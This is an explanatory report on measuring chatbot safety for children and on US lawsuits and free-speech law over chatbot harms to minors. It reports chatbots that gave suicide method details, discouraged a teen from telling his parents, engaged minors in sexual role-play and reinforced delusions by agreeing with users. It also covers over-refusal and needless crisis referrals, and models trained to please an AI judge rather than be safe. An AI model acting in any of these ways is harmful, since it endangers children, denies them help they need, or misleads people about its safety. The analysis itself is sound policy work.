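KIDBench found that models score much higher when they are told that the user is a child. Arif and colleagues rated replies from 1 to 5. When nothing in the question suggested a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When the researchers told the models that the user was aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. A company could therefore report an excellent score for children whose age it knows, while a child who gave a false birth year got much worse replies. This is a risk with ChatGPT, which never moved the Institute's adult-registered accounts to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13.

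Benchmarks are weak evidence about products because they usually test a model without the filters and instructions that a company adds to its app. Arif and colleagues also turned off the randomness in the models' replies, so each question produced only the most likely answer. This makes the experiment easier to repeat, but it misses the unlikely replies that a few children in every thousand would receive.

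Using an AI model as the judge adds another uncertainty, because a regulator who changed the judge could change a company's result even if the chatbot stayed the same. KIDBench uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chosen partly because it was consistent and cheap. It gave lower average scores than all six other models tried as judges, but the paper acknowledges that a strict judge is not necessarily an accurate one.

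### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a company runs 3,000 test chats with simulated teenagers and finds no harmful replies. If 1 in 1,000 chats produced a harmful reply, the chance of finding none in 3,000 chats would be about 5% (0.999^3000). The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. That rate would still allow up to 10,000 failures in ten million chats with real teenagers.

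If a chatbot passes every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 clean chats. Software can run that many, but people cannot grade them all, so the company would have to rely on an automated grader, which also makes mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the test chats resemble real ones. Even millions of clean chats about fractions would not show how the chatbot responds to a suicidal child.

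### Drift in long conversations

Most tests are much shorter than the conversations that worry regulators. CCDH's figure of 41% comes from opening questions, and the Chinese benchmark stops after four turns. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may send hundreds of messages in the same chat.

Safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, even in short tests. In KIDBench's simulated conversations, the quality of replies fell by as much as 0.96 points on the five-point scale. The Chinese benchmark has only ten conversations in which the user first builds a relationship and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy. GLM-4-32B, the model that did best in the benchmark's conversations overall, still helped the user towards harm in six of those ten. In an earlier review, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but struggled to keep appropriate boundaries in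 long ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios.

Suppose a chatbot has a 0.5% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn. If the turns were independent, the chance of 100 safe replies in a row would be 0.995^100, or about 61%. About 39% of 100-turn conversations would contain at least one harmful reply.

The model composes each reply from the conversation so far, so the turns are not independent and the true figure can be lower or higher than 39%. If 5% of conversations have a 10% risk at each turn and the rest have none, the average risk per turn is still 0.5%, but only about 5% of 100-turn conversations include a harmful reply. The children in those conversations would each see around ten. If the risk instead starts at 0.5% in every conversation and climbs steadily to 2% by the hundredth turn, about 72% of conversations include a harmful reply. Testing only first replies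 would not distinguish this chatbot from one whose risk stays at 0.5%. Testers need to run whole conversations and report the failure rate at different lengths.

### Refusing a child who needs help

A chatbot that refused to answer anything would score perfectly in CCDH's test, because CCDH counts only harmful replies. But it would not help a girl who wants to know whether a missed period is normal, or a boy whose friend has sent him a picture of a cut. A refusal may send them to a forum that gives worse advice.

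Some tests measure whether a chatbot's reply would help a child as well as whether it is safe. KIDBench marks down a bare refusal because a good reply must also support the child and suggest turning to a safe adult. It found that 83.8% of replies to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance when nothing indicated that the user was a child. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* also scores safety and helpfulness on one scale. *Safe-Child-LLM*, by contrast, grades how well a model refuses, so it is a poor guide to whether the model would help.

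A chatbot's referrals can also be unsafe or unnecessary. Of 65 KIDBench replies to children whose parent or relative might be hurting them, about a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without any caution. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, though the Institute's clinicians judged that none of the questions needed one. The Institute fears that teenagers who keep seeing such referrals will stop reading them.

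Clinical researchers have also found chatbots too cautious with adult-style questions. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how risky each question was. Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics. The study did not simulate minors, and the companies have since replaced the models.

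None of these tests measures how often a product refuses a teenager's ordinary questions about health, sex or drugs. A tester could add harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how long a safe dose of paracetamol takes to work, and publish the refusal rate beside the rate of harmful replies. Without both figures, a company can improve its safety score by making its chatbot less helpful.

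### Ofcom's test accounts

Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes Ofcom's work on the two services in February and March 2026 as a "behavioural audit". Researchers planned to use Ofcom's own accounts and devices to record how the services worked, and to keep contact with other users to a minimum, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which the regulator updates as it plans new research.

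Test accounts let a regulator see what a user sees without relying on the company's description. They suit questions with a fairly stable answer, such as whether a safety setting exists and whether a child could find it. Ofcom's *Transparency Notice* describes an audit in which the regulator recorded how platforms had designed their media literacy tools, how easy the tools were to find and how informative they were. A few researchers are much less likely to catch a reply that appears once in 10,000 chats. Ofcom does not appear to have published what it found on Grok, or how many prompts it used.

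Ofcom has since planned a test that is closer to what a chatbot regulator needs. Its *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, names ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie, a companion app. Researchers will follow a set procedure with invented users, some aged 13 to 17 and others adults. If the adult and teenage accounts get the same replies, the company's protections for teenagers presumably have very little effect. Ofcom expects to finish by the end of 2026 and publish the findings soon afterwards.

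The regulator also planned to test AI models through their developer interfaces in the summer. This makes it easy to send thousands of questions, but the tests can miss protections that exist only in the company's own app, so a bad result would not prove that the app is unsafe.

### What could count as proof of compliance

The least expensive way for a company to show that its chatbot is safe for children is to run a fixed test suite on each new model. OpenAI has promised new evaluations for under-18s, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, and university researchers publish benchmarks that any company can use. But once the prompts are public, a company can train its model to answer them well. Arif and colleagues used comments from their AI judge to train a safer model for children. A company could use the same technique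 to train its model to score well with the judge, which might raise the model's score more than its safety.

Outside audits are harder to manipulate than a company's own tests, and California's Adam's Law will require them. But a company can choose a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor examines, or provide a version of the chatbot with stricter settings than the public one. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that its publisher, the Youth AI Safety Institute, receives money from the technology industry, including makers of some products it evaluates. The Institute says it has full editorial independence, and it gave ChatGPT its worst possible rating, so the funding does not seem to have helped OpenAI much. CCDH has the opposite interest because it campaigns for stricter regulation. Auditors should publish their prompts after each test and let others grade a sample of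 the replies.

Incident reports, such as the annual counts of crisis referrals that some US states require, cover real users. But a company that looks less carefully for incidents has fewer to report, which is also a weakness of counts of reported abuse images.

Access to conversation logs would come closest to measuring the true failure rate. Approved researchers will be able to request such data from OpenAI under the EU's Digital Services Act. The logs would still be incomplete if a company deleted them quickly or failed to identify its underage users. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, researchers sampling at random would also have to read an average of 10,000 private conversations to find one, and many children would be very upset to learn that a stranger had read theirs. Regulators could reduce the intrusion by having the company run an approved grading program on its own logs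 and release only the counts and a small sample with names removed.

The best evidence would combine that sort of log data with secret tests. A regulator could write its own prompts, change them regularly, and test the public app after each major update. It would need accounts that the company cannot recognise. Ofcom plans to use accounts that cannot be traced to it where necessary to check compliance with section 10 of the Online Safety Act, which covers illegal content.

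Regulators would also have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, because neither the Online Safety Act nor Adam's Law sets one. The Youth AI Safety Institute expects a product to pass at least 95% of its tests on the most severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of five such harms. A company could demonstrate a 95% pass rate, at the usual level of confidence, if 59 replies in a row passed. But a chatbot with exactly that pass rate would fail one in 20 children who asked it about suicide.

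## Lawsuits by US states and families

Families and state attorneys general have sued chatbot companies under product liability and consumer protection law, two older areas of law that were not written specifically for chatbots. Product liability law compensates people injured by a defective product. Consumer protection law, which every state has in some form, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. An American jury can decide after a death whether a particular chatbot was safe enough, even though legislators have not decided how often a chatbot may respond unsafely to a child.

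### What a plaintiff must prove

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI uses both bodies of law in its ten counts. The table gives the main tests, which vary somewhat between states.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff can win |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits, and the defect caused harm | Compensation, and punitive damages for the worst conduct |
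| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn adequately, and this caused harm | The same |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused harm | The same |
| Deceptive practice | A claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | For a state: civil penalties, refunds and court orders |
| Unfair practice | The practice caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh | The same |

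A family that claims defective design does not have to prove that the company was careless, but its case is much stronger if it can point to a safer design that the company could have used. For example, the company could have made its chatbot stop a role-play when a child mentions suicide, a change that costs little and leaves the rest of the app intact. A chatbot that never writes anything harmful would not qualify, because nobody knows how to build one.

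A state can prove deception without proving that a chatbot injured anyone. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida has to show that this claim was likely to mislead reasonable parents. OpenAI can answer that "helps keep" is not a guarantee, and courts often excuse vague boasts.

Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations, because one advertisement can reach millions of people.

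### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Ofcom published its open letter on chatbots a few weeks later.

Garcia alleged that her son had used Character.AI for about ten months, that its characters had drawn him into sexual role-play, and that he had become deeply attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. In their last conversation, he said he could come home to the character, and it urged him to do so. Garcia argued that Character Technologies had released a product it knew was dangerous to children, without adequate age checks or warnings. The company offered its condolences and announced new safeguards. Google said it had not designed or managed the app.

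In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. A judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide what had caused the boy's death. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was also not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech, so the company could not use the First Amendment to end the case early.

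Judge Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a character's plea to come home, because the company designed the chatbot to express affection but the model generated the words. A trial might have clarified this, but in January 2026 the companies told the court they had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Other judges can follow Conway's ruling, but it does not bind them.

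### The Peralta case

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued Character Technologies and Google in September 2025. They alleged that she had confided to a character called Hero that she was thinking of suicide, and that the app had neither directed her to help nor alerted an adult. They also alleged that characters had engaged her in sexual conversations. Character Technologies said it was saddened by her death and had invested heavily in safety.

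In the exchanges that became public, Hero encouraged Juliana and kept talking, but did not urge her to die. The main alleged defect was therefore the lack of a crisis protocol, which no chatbot statute required in 2023. A product liability claim can proceed without such a statute, because a jury can decide that a reasonable design would have included a protocol. The January settlement also covered the Colorado litigation, so no jury will decide that question in Juliana's case.

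### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named its 2026 chatbot law, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to, according to passages from their complaint that the Florida Attorney General quotes. They later also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards on self-harm before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used. Proving this would support punitive damages.

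OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm.

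The argument about terms of use is weak because product liability law generally requires companies to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would ignore its terms. The argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts is much stronger. No verdict or settlement in the case is known.

### The state lawsuits

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company, alleging that Character Technologies had misled the public about its app's dangers to children. Texas had been investigating the company since December 2024, partly under the SCOPE Act, the state's children's online safety law. The Texas Attorney General said when announcing the investigation that the law's protections covered minors' use of AI products.

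Winning a lawsuit against Character Technologies is worth less because the company is bankrupt. US bankruptcy law pauses most private lawsuits against a bankrupt company. A state can continue a consumer protection case, but it must wait with the other creditors to collect any money.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, helped people plan killings and made children dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. It seeks penalties, damages and an order to stop OpenAI collecting data from under-13s without a parent's consent. It accuses Altman personally of approving harmful features and promoting ChatGPT as safe, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

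Florida is suing under state law rather than COPPA, the federal law on children's data, but it argues that a breach of COPPA is also an unfair practice under state law. It also argues that OpenAI must know children under 13 use ChatGPT because the press has widely reported it. This second argument is weak because the actual knowledge test normally concerns a particular child. Florida would have a stronger case if it found accounts whose users had told ChatGPT what grade they were in.

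Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a claim that lets a state act against a danger to public health (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by agreeing with them and imitating compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents about their conversations with it.

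Some of the eight also use newer laws on children. Nebraska sued partly under its age-appropriate design code, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). A court may therefore soon have to decide how a code written for online services in general applies to a chatbot. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026).

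Texas then sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October under its deceptive practices law and the SCOPE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Several passages in the Texas complaint match Florida's almost word for word, and the same private lawyer, Ashley Keller, represents both states. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) reports that Texas wants $10,000 per violation.

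The states' requests to the courts go well beyond child safety:

- Texas wants OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT altogether, and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for every new model.
- Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.
- The eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values.
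- Florida asked a court in September to halt the development of ChatGPT while its case continues.

The last three would do little to help a lonely 14-year-old using the current version. Requirements for a crisis protocol and published error rates for age prediction would help her more, and a judge could more easily check whether OpenAI had complied with them.

In response to the eight states, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system could be perfect, and that policy should apply to the whole industry, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may date from before August, when the company launched ChatGPT for Teens. The launch would not excuse earlier deception,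 but it could persuade a judge that an order is no longer necessary. The states can cite the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, in which ChatGPT gave 13-year-olds a crisis hotline less often after the launch than before it.

OpenAI will also find it hard to argue that nobody warned it. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to it and other AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). This warning helps to show what OpenAI should have known about sexual content, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company should have known about suicide.

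### The strategy used against Meta

The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. Platformer reports that in August a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million.

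The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. In August, Meta agreed to a settlement with nearly every state that included stronger protections for children. Fortune values the settlement at $18 billion, while Platformer describes that sum as the most Meta could end up paying.

The Los Angeles verdict resembles the families' claims because it concerned design and injury. New Mexico's case against Meta is closer to the states' current allegations against OpenAI. It depended on the difference between what Meta told parents and what it knew, so the state did not have to prove that Instagram had caused a particular child's illness.

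Meta could argue that federal law protected it from liability for what its users posted, but ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, which probably helps the states. However, Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that the replies are protected speech.

A consistent pattern of harm will be harder to prove against a chatbot than against Instagram. Instagram gave millions of teenagers much the same notifications and endless feed, so jurors could examine one design. ChatGPT writes a different reply each time, and a few terrible conversations do not show how often it fails. To show that, the states will need test results or OpenAI's own figures. Florida cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that used fictional 13-year-old users. This evidence is useful, but OpenAI can fairly object that the model tested is no longer in use.

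The states suing Meta had years of Meta's internal research to show jurors. Florida's complaint against OpenAI relies heavily on press reports, outside studies and the company's advertising. If the cases against OpenAI survive motions to dismiss, the states can demand the company's internal documents, which may show whether it knew its safety claims were false.

Only eight states sued together, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Of the eight states' attorneys general, all but Arizona's are Republicans. Platformer also reports that another 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI, so more may sue.

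### Could a court find that a conversation contributed to a death?

A family suing over a child's death must show that a defect in the chatbot contributed to the death, so proving that the chatbot wrote appalling things to the child is not enough. The usual test is whether the child would have died without the defect. California courts generally ask whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the death, so the chatbot does not have to be the only or main cause.

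Older American decisions often treated suicide as the person's own act, for which nobody else was liable. Courts now make exceptions, particularly if the defendant could have foreseen the death. Chat logs can be powerful evidence that it could. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If that is true, the company will have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable.

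Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells a chatbot in March that he is thinking of suicide, and he dies in June. The chat log might show that he had felt this way for a year before he installed the app, which would help the company's defense. It might also show that he wrote on 2 June that he was about to tell his mother, that the chatbot advised him not to worry her, and that he replied "ok, I won't". That would be strong evidence that the chatbot kept him from seeking help.

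The chat log would not show what happened at school that day, what he told a friend, or whether he had read worse advice elsewhere, and he may have deleted some conversations. It also cannot show whether he would have called a hotline if the chatbot had suggested one. Psychiatrists can interview his family and study his medical records, but their answer to that question would still be a judgement.

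Experts can test part of the family's argument by running the same model on the same conversation many times. Suppose it advises the boy not to worry his mother in 80 of 100 runs, but in only 3 of 100 after the experts add a crisis protocol. That would be good evidence that the missing protocol led to the bad advice, but it would not show how the boy would have responded to better advice. The experts also need the exact model he used. OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so courts may have to order companies to preserve old models as well as old messages.

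Large studies of teenagers could help show causation, if suitable ones existed. Suppose that among 1,000 distressed teenagers who use chatbots heavily, 30 attempt suicide in a year, compared with 20 in 1,000 similar teenagers who are not heavy users. If the chatbots explain the difference, they account for 10 of the 30 attempts, or one in three. A civil plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, so the family would lose on these figures alone. To meet that standard, the rate among heavy users would have to be more than double the other group's, or above 40 in 1,000. Some American courts use this doubling rule in cases about drugs and chemicals. Strong evidence from a child's own chat log could still persuade a jury, even if the average effect were small.

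No study of chatbots and suicide comes close to such figures. Florida cites a four-week experiment from the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less. But the participants largely chose how much time to spend, so the loneliness may have come first, as in the surveys of American students.

A state can avoid most of these difficulties by limiting its case to deception. Florida also claims defective design, negligence and public nuisance, which could bring larger damages but require it to prove that ChatGPT harmed Floridians.

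### Regulation by lawsuit

Companies have changed their chatbots after families sued them. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines filed their complaint, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors about a year after Garcia filed hers. Both changes came before California's first companion chatbot law took effect. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, because regulators and the press were also pressuring the companies.

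Lawsuits can also uncover information that regulators have not published. In discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, a state could ask OpenAI how often its age predictor mistakes children for adults and how often its parental alerts fail. The FTC has apparently not published any such answers from its inquiry into companion chatbots.

A grieving family has every right to accept a private settlement, but much of this evidence then never becomes public. Garcia's case ended before a trial could show how Character Technologies had tested its app, and other parents did not learn from the settlement what changes, if any, the company had agreed to make.

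Court cases are also slow when companies contest them. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and got its verdict 27 months later. A chatbot company may release several new models in that time, so a judge could order improvements to a product that no longer exists.

The state suits against OpenAI could also produce conflicting orders. A judge in Collin County, Texas, might require an evaluator to approve each new model, while a judge in Faulkner County, Arkansas, might appoint monitors with different standards. OpenAI can block minors in one state with some effort, but it cannot easily train a separate model for each county court, so the strictest judge's order could in practice determine which models are available nationwide.

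Attorneys general also choose whom to sue, and most of them are elected. Ken Paxton, who brought the Texas case, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexual images. This does not make the allegations against OpenAI less likely to be true, but a child harmed by Grok needs protection just as much, and a statute would at least bind both companies.

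States can reduce secrecy more easily than families can. A company often pays a family partly to keep the terms private, whereas an attorney general can refuse to settle unless the company publishes its safety commitments and regular test results. OpenAI would have a reason to accept those conditions, because a joint settlement with all the states would spare it from conflicting orders.

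## Free speech, platform immunity and federal law in the United States

OpenAI may be able to defeat some of the states' claims with legal arguments that do not require it to show that ChatGPT is safe for children. AI companies can use the same arguments against state chatbot laws. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government restrictions on speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. Congress can also preempt (override) state laws by passing a federal one.

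### Whose speech is a chatbot's reply?

A company can argue that a chatbot's reply is the company's own speech, because the company chose the training data, trained the model to prefer some answers to others and wrote its hidden instructions. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Character.AI filed the first motion to dismiss in any of the families' suits, and argued that the First Amendment barred all their injury claims because the claims challenged expressive speech.

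The weak point in this argument is that nobody at the company intended the particular reply, or even read it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that would still hold if the network left those choices to an AI tool.

Users also have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, applies the same idea to chatbots. She told Bloomberg Government that without this right, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. This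 is probably the civil liberties groups' best argument, because a power to control what chatbots tell children would pass to whichever party governs next.

A third view is that the output is nobody's speech, because a model has no message of its own. Judge Conway left that possibility open in the Garcia case. The argument is convincing for a missing age check, but much less so for a reply that tells a 16-year-old girl how contraception works, because she seems to have as much right to read that reply as a leaflet with the same words.

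The user's right is therefore the most secure basis for protecting replies. But it only requires a court to examine the rule, and the result depends largely on how strictly the court does so.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest as well, and few laws pass this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

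In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California's studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression, but not that the games caused it. The Court also rejected the argument that games deserve less protection because the player takes part in the story. A chatbot company would cite both points, and the research on chatbots and distress likewise shows correlation but not causation.

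In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because states could already keep such material from children and the majority thought the checks burdened adults only incidentally.

The Constitution protected a child's access to the games in *Brown*, but not to the pornography in *Paxton*. A court reviewing a chatbot rule will therefore ask mainly which kind of material the rule covers.

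### Four rules under these tests

States can require a company to disclose plain facts about its service, such as "you are talking to an AI", under a lighter test than either of these. A warning that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors is closer to an opinion. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law requiring mental health warnings on social media. In the group's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) objects that the law makes services act as the state's "mouthpieces". Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* adds that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. An appeals court also struck health warnings out of the Texas law whose age checks the Supreme Court later upheld. A state would do well to keep the "not human" notice separate from any health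 advice, so that the notice can survive if a court blocks the advice.

*Paxton* gives a state good grounds to require an age check on an erotic companion app. The state would have weaker grounds to require one for all users of a general-purpose chatbot, which mostly produces text that children have a right to read. Courts disagree about how far *Paxton* extends. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that a similar Mississippi law was probably unconstitutional, although he let the state enforce it during the appeal. Techdirt, a technology blog that opposes such laws, has criticized the spread of age checks beyond pornography.

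Under New York's chatbot law, an adult who refuses the age check can still use the chatbot, but only the version for minors, which cannot give replies framed as opinions. A court would have to decide how heavy a burden that is.

**A ban on sexual role-play with minors** is the easiest of the four to defend. Since 1968 the Supreme Court has let states keep sexual material from minors if it is patently offensive and has no serious value for them. Explicit role-play with a 13-year-old would nearly always meet that standard, but the standard would not support a ban on romance. Adam's Law in California requires companies to take reasonable measures against a chatbot "expressing romantic interest" in a child. That requirement could affect a chatbot that reads Romeo's lines with a pupil before an English exam.

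A ban on "manipulative" engagement is the most exposed to constitutional challenge. A regulator who objects to a chatbot saying "I'll be lonely without you" objects to what the words mean, which suggests that strict scrutiny would apply. The state would then need better evidence of harm than anyone has. Terms such as "excessive" praise are also vague, and a company that cannot tell what a law forbids can challenge it on that ground alone.

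The state's best answer is that the message is a false commercial claim, because the software is not lonely and the First Amendment does not protect misleading statements made to sell a product. That argument is strong when a character begs a child not to cancel a subscription, but weaker when the child is only saying goodnight. States have had more success regulating features that do not depend on a message's wording. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, left most of California's limits on addictive feeds in place but blocked a rule on showing minors how many likes a post had received.

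### What the courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on a companion chatbot law like California's or Washington's. The closest guides are the cases on age-appropriate design codes and a dispute about nudification tools.

A federal judge blocked California's design code in 2023. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the code's risk assessments were probably unconstitutional, because they made companies give opinions on which content could harm children and then act against it. The court sent the rest back to the judge, who blocked the whole code again in March 2025, partly because phrases such as "materially detrimental" were too vague. The Ninth Circuit appears to have narrowed that order in 2026. NetChoice sued over Maryland's code in February 2025. In November 2026 it also sued New York over its SAFE for Kids Act and Vermont, presumably over the code due to take effect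 there in January. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) covers both suits.

The California decision suggests that Adam's Law may be open to a similar challenge, because it also requires companies to assess risks to children before release. California can argue that a company assessing its own chatbot is testing a product, whereas a social network would be judging what its users wrote. The difference is real, but a court that regards a chatbot's replies as protected speech might not accept this argument.

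Minnesota's ban on AI nudification took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It covers technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to a picture that did not show one. xAI sued five days before the ban began, arguing that it restricted too much lawful speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

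An appeals court temporarily blocked the ban on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither order is a final ruling on whether the ban is constitutional. A state could make such a law legally safer by limiting it to nudified images of identifiable children, which have very little constitutional protection.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argues that chatbot bills repeat social media laws that courts have already blocked. It cites a New York bill that would have shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever a user seemed to mention self-harm. FIRE is right to object to this bill, because the shutdown would cut off a distressed child at the worst moment. Its general prediction that courts will block chatbot laws too looks less certain since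 the Ohio decision.

### Does Section 230 cover text the company's own model wrote?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also overrides state laws that conflict with it, so it could block lawsuits under a chatbot statute as well as ordinary injury claims. But it does not protect anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. A company whose model generated a reply seems to fit that description.

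Suppose a girl asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly. Section 230 probably protects the company if the chatbot shows her a paragraph copied from a forum, with a link, but it probably doesn't if the chatbot writes a starvation plan from what the model learned in training. A summary of five forum posts falls somewhere between and would be hard to classify.

Companies make two main arguments that Section 230 gives them immunity for what their chatbots write. The first is that the user's request produces the reply, so the chatbot is a neutral tool. Courts ask whether a service materially contributed to whatever made the content unlawful. If a man dictates a threat and the chatbot only corrects his spelling, the chatbot has not materially contributed to the threat. If a child asks for help and the chatbot writes a dangerous plan, the model has supplied the dangerous part. The second argument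 is that a model only recombines what other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines that show extracts from web pages, but most of a model's sentences do not appear in any source.

Another argument for immunity is that, without it, a start-up that could be sued over any of its chatbot's millions of replies might make the chatbot refuse every question about sex, drugs or depression. Child safety groups can answer that Congress wrote Section 230 for services that could not read everything their users posted, whereas a chatbot company can check each reply before a child sees it.

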